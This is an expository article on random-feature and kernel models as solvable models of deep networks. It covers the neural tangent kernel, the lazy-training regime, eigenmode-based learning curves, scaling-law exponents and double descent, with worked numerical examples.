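# Random-feature and kernel models as solvable models of deep neural networks

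## Networks in which only the last layer is trained

A random-feature model is a neural network whose hidden layers are fixed at random values, so training adjusts only the last, linear layer. As the number of hidden units goes to infinity, the model becomes a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Theorists can solve both models exactly, deriving the test error as a function of the amount of data, the number of hidden units and the training time. The solutions reproduce some well-known regularities of deep networks, including double descent (a test error that falls, rises and falls again as the model grows) and the power laws that relate the performance of language models to their scale. Neither model captures feature learning, in which training reshapes the hidden layers to suit the data.

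### A frozen hidden layer and ridge regression

The simplest case has two layers. For an input vector x the network computes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Each hidden unit takes the dot product of the input x with its own weight vector w_i and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs, weighted by a_i. If gradient descent trains both sets of weights, the training error is a non-convex function of them, and no general formula gives the weights at which training ends.

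Now draw the w_i at random and freeze them. The N numbers σ(w_i·x) become fixed features of the input, and f is linear in the a_i, the only unknowns left. Take P training examples x_μ with targets y_μ, collect the features in a matrix Φ with one row per example and one column per feature, and minimize the squared error plus a ridge, which is a penalty δ on the squared size of the weights:

Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² + δ Σ_i a_i².

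Setting the derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations whose solution is

a = (ΦᵀΦ + δI)^(-1) Φᵀy.

This is ridge regression, a standard statistical method. When δ is above zero, the matrix in brackets has an inverse, so there is exactly one solution, and gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches it from any starting point. In the "ridgeless" limit, where δ tends to zero, a model with more features than examples can usually fit every training point, and the formula gives the fit with the smallest weights.

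### Kernels, and how many features they need

A little algebra turns the same solution into a form in which the weights no longer appear:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)^(-1) y.

Here K is a P-by-P table of inner products between the features of every pair of training examples, and k(x) lists the inner products between the new input and each of them. A function that gives the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their features is called a kernel, and it is all the predictor needs. Dividing each feature by √N, which only rescales the weights and the ridge, makes the kernel of the random-feature model an average over hidden units:

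K_N(x, x') = (1/N) Σ_i σ(w_i·x) σ(w_i·x').

By the law of large numbers, this average converges to its expected value over the distribution of the random weights as N grows. The limit is a deterministic kernel that depends only on σ and that distribution.

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) starts instead from the kernel and uses random features to approximate it with less computation. The table K grows with the square of the number of examples, and training a kernel machine on half a million examples could take days. By Bochner's theorem, the Fourier transform of a kernel that depends only on the difference x − x' is a probability distribution when suitably scaled. The method draws frequency vectors w from this distribution and uses cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) as features, so that the average of their products equals the kernel in expectation. For a given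 pair of inputs, the probability that the average over N draws differs from the kernel by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Nε²/2). About 1,060 draws are therefore enough for an error below 0.1 with 99% confidence, and halving the error quadruples that number. For the error bound to hold for all pairs in a bounded region at once, N must also grow in proportion to the input dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

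Rahimi and Recht's experiments went better than such bounds suggest, with one exception. On a census regression task with 18,000 examples, 500 random frequencies gave an error of 5% in 36 seconds, against 9% in 13 minutes for an exact kernel machine. The exception was a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, where 5,000 frequencies gave an error of 11.6%, while the exact method reached 2.2% in 44 hours. Random features built from randomly shifted grids also reached 2.2%, in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht attributed the difference to the grids preserving locality in the input space. When the features cannot adapt, performance depends heavily on which ones the designer chose.

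### Two limits of infinite width

The link between random networks and kernels is older than this paper. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes, at infinite width, a Gaussian process: a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The reason is the central limit theorem, since the output is a sum of many independent contributions. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to any depth. Once layer l − 1 is Gaussian, layer l is again a sum of independent terms, and its kernel follows from the one below:

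K^l(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[σ(z(x)) σ(z(x'))],

where z is a Gaussian process with kernel K^(l−1), and σ_w² and σ_b² set the variances of the random weights and biases. Bayesian inference with this process has a mean prediction of exactly the ridge-regression form above, with the variance of the assumed noise in place of δ.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that when only the output layer of an infinitely wide network is trained, by gradient descent to convergence, the predictions over random initializations follow the Bayesian posterior of the Gaussian process. The 2017 paper had also compared the Gaussian process with networks trained in the ordinary way on two image-classification datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its best results were competitive with those of the trained networks and often better, and the trained networks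 approached its accuracy as they grew wider. This looked encouraging for fixed features, although the test covered only fully connected networks, not the convolutional ones that people actually use for images.

Real training changes all the layers. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a second limit that allows for this. For a network with parameters θ_p they defined the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as

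Θ(x, x') = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f(x')/∂θ_p).

Under gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps, the output at any input x obeys

df(x)/dt = −Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ) (f(x_μ) − y_μ).

A correction at a training point x_μ therefore changes f(x) in proportion to the kernel between x and x_μ. The equation holds for every network, but it is of little use when Θ depends on the random initialization and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width the kernel becomes deterministic and stays constant during training, so the equation for f becomes linear.

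It may seem odd that the lower layers train while the hidden representation stands still. Each hidden activation changes by a vanishing amount, but there are so many of them that together they shift the output by a finite one. The network then coincides with its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights θ(0),

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ_p (∂f_0(x)/∂θ_p) (θ_p − θ_p(0)),

which is linear in the weight changes and still nonlinear in x. Lee and colleagues checked how fast finite networks approach this state by training networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the kernel fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

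The tangent-kernel model is also a random-feature model. Its features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter, taken at initialization and fixed during training. In the two-layer network, the feature for a_i is σ(w_i·x), and the features for w_i are the components of a_i σ'(w_i·x) x. Results for ridge regression on fixed features therefore still apply, with a different kernel. However, when all layers are trained, the distribution of predictions over initializations is still Gaussian but is no longer the Bayesian posterior of any model.

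### Output scale decides whether features move

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) traced the freezing of features to the scale of the model's output rather than to infinite width. If almost any smooth model starts with zero output and that output is multiplied by a large factor s, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/s to fit the same targets. The derivatives hardly change over that distance, so the model follows its own linearization, a regime they called lazy training, up to an output error that also shrinks as 1/s.

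In wide networks, the factor is part of the parameterization, the convention that fixes how weights and outputs scale with width. If a two-layer network divides the sum over its N units by √N, then N units moving together can change the output by one if each shifts by about 1/√N. This shift vanishes as N grows, which puts the network in the lazy regime. If the network instead divides by N, each unit must shift by an amount of order one, regardless of N. The hidden weights then move substantially, and the infinitely wide network learns features. For two layers, theorists call this the mean-field limit. Later work extended the 1/N scaling to networks of any depth, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

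The same finite network can learn features or train lazily, depending on the scale of its output. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a two-layer network with 200 hidden units is trained to imitate a "teacher" network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely move, though the training loss still falls. Lazy training usually lowers accuracy on images. Chizat and colleagues found that a linearized convolutional network reached 61.7% on CIFAR-10, against 89.7% for the standard version. But Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models takes place close to the linear regime.

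### Eigenmodes

A fixed kernel makes some functions much easier to learn than others, and its eigenmodes put numbers on the difference. They are the functions e_k that the kernel merely rescales when one averages over the distribution of inputs:

average over x' of K(x, x') e_k(x') = λ_k e_k(x).

The modes are uncorrelated, much like principal components, and any target that the kernel can learn is a weighted sum of them. Jacot and colleagues showed that under gradient descent on the squared error, the remaining error along mode k shrinks as e^(−λ_k t), so a mode with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times longer to learn.

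Two exponents summarize a learning problem in these terms. The spectral exponent α describes how fast the eigenvalues fall, with λ_k proportional to k^(−α). The target exponent β describes how the target's variance is spread over the modes, with the variance in mode k proportional to k^(−β). When β is large, the target is concentrated in the modes that the kernel learns first. The power laws are an assumption, which Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) motivate in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* by pointing out that the principal components of natural images and text have power-law spectra, and that this property persists after a mapping into a feature space. As is common in this literature, they also assume that the features are independent Gaussian variables. This is convenient but cannot be literally true, because all the features are functions of the same input.

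When the modes' contributions to the error follow a power law, the total error does too. Suppose training has captured the first k modes and none of the others. The remaining error is the sum of j^(−β) over all j above k, which for β > 1 is close to k^(1−β)/(β−1). With β = 2, doubling the number of captured modes halves the error. The next step is to calculate how many modes training can capture with a given amount of data, width or training time.

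### The curves that need explaining

Under a scaling law, test error falls as a power law in some resource. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form L(X) = L_∞ + A X^(−p), where X is model size, data or compute, L_∞ is the error that remains however large X becomes, and p is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes, the excess error L(X) − L_∞ is a straight line. In the solvable models, the resources are the number of features N, the number of training examples P, the number of training steps t, and the compute C, which equals N times t when each step uses one fresh example.

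The measured curves come mostly from language models, where by convention N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted power laws for the loss in parameters, data, compute and training steps. The exponents are small, and the one for model size is about 0.076, according to stevenc81's blog post *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question*. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 16%.

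Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) corrected the advice drawn from those fits in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded from more than 400 training runs that parameters and tokens should grow at equal rates. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter, and it outperformed Gopher, a much larger model with a similar compute budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier preference for large models to extrapolation from the early part of training runs.

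The Chinchilla formula adds a floor and two power laws:

L(N, D) = L_∞ + A N^(−a) + B D^(−b).

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the law with equal exponents for model size N and data D, and found a = b ≈ 0.35. Since compute C is roughly 6ND, minimizing the loss at fixed compute makes both N and D grow as C^0.5. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the fitted floor, then falls as C^(−0.18), so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. This reduction is not directly comparable with the much smaller figure of 16%, which describes growth in parameters alone and comes from the 2020 law for model size, which has no floor. Comparing a theoretical exponent with a measured one therefore requires checking what floor, if any, the fit subtracted.

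The formula deserves only moderate trust. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data and found that the coefficients published in 2022 do not fit them well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the full dataset well but predicts poorly when it is fitted only to small runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The even split between size and data seems more reliable. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found exponents of about 0.50 for both in a different class of language model, though the optimum used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. A theory should therefore account for the power-law shape, the small exponents and the near-even split before it is expected to match the fitted values to two decimal places.

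### Why begin with the linear case

A two-layer network with a frozen hidden layer is a useful starting point, though far from a language model, partly because it is tractable. Training it is a convex problem, so one can analyze training from beginning to end without worrying about where it gets stuck. The solution also depends on the features through the matrix ΦᵀΦ, and random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, predicts the eigenvalues of such matrices very accurately. In large systems the test error barely differs from one random draw of the data to the next, as Kramp and colleagues confirm for their model, so a formula for the average error also describes a single run. Simon and colleagues liken such solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which give physicists intuition for systems they cannot solve.

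These models are tractable, and they are connected to real networks in two ways. First, any architecture enters the linear regime in suitable limits, so the linear model is the exact limit of a family that contains the networks of interest. Second, every standard network is linear in its last-layer weights once its features are fixed. If we replace a trained network's output layer with a new one fitted to fresh data by ridge regression, the theory therefore applies, with the kernel defined by the trained features. The data must be fresh because the formulas require the features to be independent of the examples used to fit the output layer.

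The obvious objection to random-feature models is that they cannot learn features, although deep learning displaced hand-designed features because networks learn better ones. Simon and colleagues concede that linearized networks often overstate how much data a task needs, and that they avoid the non-convex optimization that makes deep learning hard to analyze. Random features need more data because they align poorly with the target. If a target depends on a single direction in a hundred-dimensional space, a random hidden unit typically has an overlap of only about 0.1 with that direction, whereas training can align the unit with it. Supporters of the linear models can answer that these models provide a baseline. Without the exact error of fixed features, nobody can tell how much of a trained network's advantage comes from changing them.

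## Kernel regression: predicting test error from the amount of data

The exact error of a fixed-feature model is easiest to calculate at infinite width, where the kernel is deterministic and only the number of training examples P limits the fit. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020), Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived a formula for the average test error of kernel ridge regression at any P, which they developed further in 2021. The formula uses the kernel's eigenvalues λ_k, the target's coefficients v_k along the eigenmodes, and the ridge δ. Peter Sollich had obtained a similar result for Gaussian processes about twenty years earlier. The compact version below comes from *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021).

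### The effective ridge

The calculation starts by solving one equation for a single unknown, the effective ridge κ:

P = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ) + δ/κ.

The right-hand side falls as κ rises, so each P has exactly one positive solution, and more data means a smaller κ. Each term of the sum is the learned fraction of a mode,

L_k = λ_k/(λ_k + κ).

If the target has coefficient v_k along mode k, the fitted function has coefficient L_k v_k on average. The learned fraction L_k is 91% when the eigenvalue λ_k is ten times κ, 50% when it equals κ, and 9% when it is a tenth of κ. Plotted against the logarithm of the eigenvalue, L_k is an S-shaped curve centred on κ, and more data shifts the curve towards smaller eigenvalues.

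The equation limits the sum of the learned fractions. Each training example supplies one linear equation, so P examples can determine only P combinations of coefficients. With no ridge, the learned fractions therefore add up to P. Simon and colleagues proved that the sum is exactly P for every training set, not just on average, and for any complete set of orthogonal functions. A positive ridge makes the sum smaller. No kernel can therefore learn every mode well, and raising the eigenvalue of one mode can only reduce the learned fractions of the others.

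The eigenvalues determine how the budget is divided among the modes. Ridgeless regression picks the fit with the smallest weights, and the squared size of the weights needed to produce a given amount of mode k is proportional to 1/λ_k. The fit therefore relies on modes with large eigenvalues. Modes with very small eigenvalues are too many and too weak to distinguish with P points. In the equation, each of these modes contributes about λ_k/κ, which has the same form as the ridge term δ/κ, so the weak modes act like an additional ridge equal to the sum of their eigenvalues. This is why κ stays above zero even when δ is zero, and why a limited dataset acts like a threshold on eigenvalues.

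The parity function, a classic hard problem, shows how tight the budget can be. It takes d binary inputs and returns +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. For kernels that do not change when the inputs are rotated, which include the NTK of any fully connected network, parity has the smallest eigenvalue in a family of 2^(d−1) modes (for odd d). Its learned fraction is therefore at most P/2^(d−1), from which Simon and colleagues deduce that the test error is at least (1 − P/2^(d−1))². For d = 21, reducing the error to a quarter of the target's variance takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

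### From learned fractions to test error

Once κ is known, the average squared error on new data is

E = E_0 [Σ_k (1 − L_k)² v_k² + ε²], with E_0 = P/(P − Σ_k L_k²).

Here ε² is the variance of random noise in the labels, and the formula includes this noise in the test labels too. The sum adds up the average error from the unlearned part of each mode. The factor E_0 is always above one and measures overfitting. On P training points, an unlearned mode looks like noise, and the fit partly follows it by distorting the coefficients of the learned modes. E_0 becomes very large when the first P modes use up the whole budget. This happens when the eigenvalues drop sharply near mode P, and it produces the peak in double descent.

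Deriving the formula requires averaging the inverse of a large matrix over all possible training sets, and in general that average depends on the detailed shape of the eigenfunctions. Bordelon and colleagues avoided this problem by adding one example at a time and averaging the numerator and denominator of each correction separately. They got the same answer with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Simon and colleagues made the approximation explicit by replacing the values e_k(x) with independent Gaussian variables of the same variance. After this step, the data affect the learning curve only through the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, so two datasets that agree on these have the same curve.

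*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) explains why this replacement can work even though the true features are not independent. The error depends on the features through their covariance matrices, and when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, these matrices become indistinguishable from those of Gaussian features. This is called Gaussian universality. It is a result about large systems, so whether it holds for a particular kernel and dataset has to be tested by experiment.

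Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on 8,000 MNIST images, which they treated as the entire population. They computed the eigenmodes of a three-layer NTK from the 8,000-by-8,000 kernel matrix, projected the labels onto them, and predicted the error after training on a subset. The predicted error matched that of both kernel regression and a trained network. In a synthetic test with 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the modes of a wide Gaussian kernel formed groups, including 20 linear modes and 210 quadratic ones. When the ridge was small, the error dropped sharply near P = 20 and again near P = 210, as the threshold passed each group. Simon and colleagues found similar agreement on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, both for the NTK and for networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. In one of their experiments, the agreement persisted at widths as small as 20.

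These results support the Gaussian assumption, but they are not forecasts, because the researchers needed the test labels to predict the MNIST curve and had to compute the eigenmodes numerically from the complete dataset. Some authors therefore call the formula the "omniscient" risk estimator. The tests also used small datasets and mostly simple kernels. Others have since applied similar equations to kernels taken from trained networks.

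### The exponent of the data law

Now take the power laws λ_k = k^(−α) and v_k² = k^(−β), with α and β above 1 and with neither noise nor ridge. Replacing the sum in the equation for κ by an integral, and substituting k = κ^(−1/α) u, gives

P ≈ F κ^(−1/α), where F = ∫ du/(1 + u^α) = (π/α)/sin(π/α), with u running from 0 to ∞.

So κ ≈ (F/P)^α. Setting λ_k = κ gives the threshold mode k* ≈ P/F, so the number of modes above the threshold grows in proportion to the amount of data.

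The error has two parts. Modes beyond k* are almost entirely missing and contribute the tail sum from before, about k*^(−(β−1))/(β−1). Modes before k* are nearly complete, with a missing fraction of about κ/λ_k = κk^α, and they contribute κ² times the sum of k^(2α−β) up to k*. If β − 1 is less than 2α, the modes just before the threshold dominate this second sum, and it scales as k*^(−(β−1)) too. The prefactor E_0 tends to a constant, equal to α. The total error therefore follows

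E ∝ P^(−(β−1)).

If β − 1 exceeds 2α, the target has so little variance in the high modes that the strongest modes contribute most of the error. The missing fraction of each of these modes is small and proportional to κ, so the error is proportional to κ², which gives E ∝ P^(−2α). Bordelon and colleagues combine both cases in the exponent min(β − 1, 2α).

α drops out of the first case because a steeper spectrum lowers both the threshold κ and the eigenvalues, so the number of modes above the threshold remains proportional to P. The error then depends on how the kernel ranks the modes and how much of the target's variance lies far down that ranking. The choice of kernel still matters a great deal, because β describes the target in that kernel's modes and changes with the kernel.

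If α = β = 1.5, then F is about 2.42, and P = 100 gives κ ≈ 0.0038 and a threshold near mode 41. Because the learned fractions fall off gradually, 100 examples do not fully capture the first 100 modes. About half of the sum of the learned fractions comes from modes beyond the hundredth, each of which has a learned fraction of 21% or less. The test error is about 14% of the target's variance. With 10,000 examples, κ is a thousand times smaller, the threshold is near mode 4,100, and the error is about 1.4%. A hundred times as much data reduces the error tenfold, as the exponent β − 1 = 0.5 implies.

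The power law describes large P, and the start of the curve can look quite different. Simon and colleagues show that for a target consisting of a single mode, the first few examples increase the test error if

λ_k < Σ_j λ_j² / (2(Σ_j λ_j + δ)).

With α = 1.5 and no ridge, this holds for every mode from the third onwards. The regression fits the unlearned pattern as a mixture of stronger modes, and predicting zero everywhere would give a lower error. Unlike double descent, this effect does not require a sharp drop in the spectrum.

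### Label noise and the choice of ridge

Real labels contain errors, and this noise changes the exponent. Classical results in statistics gave one rate for kernel ridge regression, while newer work, including that of Bordelon and colleagues, found a faster one. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, showed that the difference came from the noise. The classical analysis assumed noisy labels and a carefully tuned ridge, while the newer work assumed no noise. An earlier suggestion was that the classical results covered the worst case and the newer ones the typical case.

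Without a ridge, the fit passes through every noisy label. The noise adds (E_0 − 1)ε² to the error on clean test labels, which for a power-law spectrum is about (α − 1)ε² however large P becomes. The learning curve starts with the noise-free slope β − 1 and then levels off, at about half the noise variance when α = 1.5.

A ridge can prevent this. When δ/P is larger than the value that κ would have without a ridge, κ is approximately δ/P, so the ridge sets the threshold and the data no longer does. A high threshold leaves out more of the target. A low threshold lets in more noise, since the noise contribution is roughly ε² times the number of modes above the threshold divided by P. As long as β − 1 is below 2α, the best compromise is a ridge that scales as P^(1−α/β), and the error in excess of the noise then falls as

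P^(−(β−1)/β).

In the worked example, the exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so a hundred times the data reduces the excess error by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. The best δ in this case does not depend on P. Without noise, the same constant ridge would only increase the error, because it also gives an exponent of 1/3 once P is large, while using no ridge would give 1/2.

The slower rate appears only after the noise-free error has fallen to about the level of the noise, which happens when P^(−(β−1)) is comparable to ε². With β = 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.01, this takes on the order of 10,000 examples. With cleaner labels, it may take more data than is available. An exponent fitted to one part of a learning curve can therefore give misleading predictions for larger datasets.

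Cui and colleagues checked these predictions on real data to which they added Gaussian noise. They used 70,000 MNIST digits labelled odd or even, 14,702 Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts and coats, and 21,263 superconducting materials, for which the task was to predict the critical temperature. They estimated both exponents from the kernel matrix and the targets rather than fitting them to the learning curves. Their estimates, converted to the notation used here, are as follows.

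| Data and kernel | α | β | Predicted exponent, no noise | Predicted exponent, noise and best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, polynomial | 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, polynomial | 1.3 | 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Superconductors, Gaussian | 2.7 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Without a ridge, the measured curves followed the predicted slopes, and at high noise they levelled off on both image datasets. A single Fashion-MNIST curve showed the change from one regime to the other. The evidence for the tuned-ridge exponent is weaker. MNIST appeared to reach the slower rate, but Fashion-MNIST did not within the available data, and the two slopes were too close to distinguish for the superconductor data. The spectra of real data are also only roughly power laws, so the estimates of α and β depend somewhat on the fitting method.

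All the predicted exponents are small, and those without noise are close to the data exponent of about 0.35 fitted to language models. This similarity is weak evidence at best of a connection, since language models use a different loss function and change their features during training. The small exponents do show that a fixed kernel can produce a slow power law on real data without any special mechanism.

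### Learning curves from raw data statistics

All the predictions so far required computing the eigenmodes numerically, which explains little about why a given dataset is easy or hard. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaced that computation with a formula. The method uses the kernel function, the covariance matrix of the inputs and a decomposition of the target into polynomials, without constructing or diagonalizing a kernel matrix.

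The method applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their dot product. For inputs of equal length, such a kernel is a power series in the dot product, with coefficients c_ℓ/ℓ!. Let γ_i be the variance of the data along its i-th principal component, and let z_i be the coordinate in that direction, rescaled to unit variance. The proposed eigenmodes are products of Hermite polynomials in the z_i. Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution, and the first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A mode of total degree ℓ has eigenvalue c_ℓ times the product of the γ_i, each raised to the mode's degree in z_i. For example, the mode z_1z_2 has eigenvalue c_2γ_1γ_2.

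For a Gaussian kernel of width w, each additional power of z_i multiplies the eigenvalue by γ_i/w². Kernel regression therefore learns simple functions of the high-variance directions first, and needs far more data to learn complicated functions of the low-variance directions. Karkada and colleagues proved that the formula becomes exact for Gaussian data when the kernel is very wide. For other data, they offer it as a hypothesis to test. The formula also assumes that the inputs themselves are Gaussian, which is a much stronger assumption than the Gaussian assumption about the eigenfunctions.

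The datasets were CIFAR-5m (over five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The kernels included the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel (which decays exponentially with distance) and the NTK of a ReLU network. Some targets were synthetic polynomials, and others were real labels, such as whether an image showed a vehicle or an animal, or whether a digit was even or odd. For each target, the researchers estimated up to 30,000 polynomial coefficients from 80,000 labelled samples. The Hermite polynomials overlap slightly on real images, so the researchers first made them orthogonal to avoid counting the same variance twice. They then put the eigenvalues and coefficients into the equations for κ and E.

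The predicted curves closely followed the measured errors, averaged over up to 50 training runs. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the method also predicted how many examples it takes to reach an error of 0.5, including the constant factor, which a scaling exponent does not determine. A model that gave the inputs equal variance in all directions did much worse, so accurate prediction requires the information in the covariance matrix. In one comparison, the formula was more accurate than numerical diagonalization of a 25,000-by-25,000 kernel matrix, whose predictions got worse as the number of training examples approached the size of the matrix.

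Karkada and colleagues also found that the formula breaks down for narrow kernels and, with some kernels, for low-dimensional data. In a test on Gaussian data whose largest variance was 0.83, the predicted eigenvalues became wrong once the width of a Gaussian kernel fell to about 1, because high-degree terms no longer shrank fast enough. The Laplace and ReLU kernels are not smooth where the two inputs coincide, and the formula works for them only if all inputs have nearly the same length. This requires variance spread over many directions, with an effective dimension (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i² of about 20 or more. To meet this condition, the researchers partly equalized the variances of the image data and rescaled each image to unit length. Without the rescaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels did not match the measured curves. The formula worked for the Gaussian kernel on unprocessed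 CIFAR-5m images with an effective dimension of only 9.

The formula also needs data that is close enough to Gaussian, and it is less accurate on simpler datasets. Agreement declined from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and was poor for a table of mushroom characteristics, whose principal components are far from Gaussian. Bordelon and colleagues had found excellent agreement on MNIST using numerically computed eigenmodes, so the weak point there is the formula for the eigenmodes, and the equation for κ still holds.

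The title's phrase "only raw data statistics" also needs some qualification. The polynomial coefficients come from 80,000 labels, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that completely decomposing the target would be as hard as the original learning problem. The method can predict learning curves up to roughly the number of samples used for the decomposition, so it does not extrapolate from a small dataset to a large one. Its practical advantage is that one decomposition works for many kernels.

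### Finite width, training time and changing kernels

The results above assume an infinitely wide model, trained to convergence, with a fixed kernel. A finite number of features imposes a threshold on eigenvalues, much as a finite number of examples does, and the two limits interact. Stopping training early has an effect similar to adding a ridge, and Simon and colleagues treat P/δ as an effective training time. Kramp and colleagues follow each mode through training under the same assumption of Gaussian features.

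A change in the kernel is harder to include because the eigenmodes then depend on the data. Some of the kernel's predictions may still hold, however. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks in the feature-learning regime on one polynomial target at a time, using Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m images, and counted the steps needed to reach an error of 0.1. The networks learned the polynomials in the order of the predicted NTK eigenvalues, but the number of steps grew only as λ_k^(−1/2). A polynomial with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller took about ten times as long to learn, whereas with a fixed kernel it would take a hundred times as long.

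## Finite width: double descent and the limits set by model size and data

A network with a finite number N of frozen features is limited by both N and the number of examples P, because it can combine only N randomly chosen functions. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error when both limits matter. They took the two-layer network with a frozen hidden layer and a ridge penalty, drew the inputs uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, and let N, P and d go to infinity together with N/d and P/d fixed. Sending N to infinity first, as in the kernel limit, would hide every effect that depends on the ratio of features to examples.

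### Replacing the nonlinearity with noise

The difficulty is the nonlinear function σ. When d is large, the input z to a hidden unit is close to a standard Gaussian variable (after suitable scaling), so one can split the unit's output into a constant, a linear part and a leftover:

σ(z) = μ_0 + μ_1 z + μ_* r(z).

Here μ_0 is the average output, μ_1 is the slope of the best linear fit, and r(z) has unit variance and no correlation with z. For ReLU, μ_1 is 0.5 and μ_* is about 0.30, so the linear part accounts for about 73% of the output's variance.

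The leftover is a deterministic function of the input, but across many units it behaves like noise. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by 1/√d, and the correlation between the leftovers of two units is of order 1/d, the square of that overlap. Mei and Montanari compared the network with a model that replaces the leftover r with independent Gaussian noise for every unit and every example, and proved that both have the same test error in the limit they studied. The noise model is linear regression on noisy linear measurements of the input, which random matrix theory can solve. Their result proves one case of the Gaussian universality on which the kernel formulas rely.

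The replacement also shows that, with N and P proportional to d, the features carry only linear information about the input. The network therefore cannot learn any nonlinear part of the target. That part acts as extra label noise, and its variance stays in the test error however large N/d and P/d become. Mei and Montanari cite an earlier proof that fitting polynomials of degree k takes at least about d^k random features, even with unlimited data. For d = 100, quadratic terms need on the order of 10,000 features. The same kind of counting explains the drops near 20 and 210 examples in the synthetic test by Bordelon and colleagues. Real inputs have a few strong directions and many weak ones, which makes these drops more gradual.

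### Why the error peaks

When N grows at fixed P, the formula gives double descent, with test error peaking at N = P. This is the interpolation threshold, the smallest width at which the network can usually fit every training label. At that width the feature matrix Φ is square and only one set of weights fits all the labels. Those weights are typically huge because Φ is close to singular. In simulations with d = 100 and 300 examples, averages over 20 runs followed the formula closely. The penalty on the weights rose up to the threshold and shrank beyond it, so by that measure the networks became simpler as they widened past the threshold.

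Ordinary linear regression shows the mechanism with less algebra. Suppose we fit P = 100 examples using d independent inputs of equal variance, with one weight per input and no ridge. Label noise of variance ε² then adds about

ε² d/(P − d) for d < P, and ε² P/(d − P) for d > P

to the test error. The multiplier is 1 for 50 inputs, 9 for 90, 10 for 110, 1 again for 200 and 0.11 for 1,000.

Below the threshold, the P − d spare examples average out the noise, but with 100 examples and 90 inputs, only ten are spare. The sampled inputs also vary little along some directions. Random matrix theory puts the smallest sample variance at about (1 − √(d/P))² times the true variance, or 9% for 50 inputs but only 0.3% for 90. Regression divides by this sample variance, so a little noise produces a large weight. Above the threshold, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest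 weights spreads the noise thinly over the surplus inputs.

The fit can be poor even when the noise term is small. With 1,000 equally important inputs, 100 examples determine only a tenth of the target, and the fit misses the rest. Adding weights to this simple model also means adding inputs, which makes the problem harder. In a random-feature model, N can grow while the inputs and the target stay the same. Mei and Montanari found that, at any given ridge penalty, the error is then lowest when N is much larger than P.

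They also found a peak without label noise. Linear regression with fewer input variables than examples recovers a noiseless linear target exactly, so it has no such peak. With random features, the N available functions cannot represent the target exactly, and the part they miss acts as noise.

### What a ridge does, and what learned features do

A ridge penalty δ adds δ to every eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, which makes a real difference only to the small ones. In the example with 90 inputs, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.26 and a typical one is about 100. Setting δ = 1 reduces the noise variance along the weakest direction by a factor of about 23, but shrinks the weight along a typical direction by only 1%. With the best ridge penalty at each width, Mei and Montanari's curve falls steadily, with no peak.

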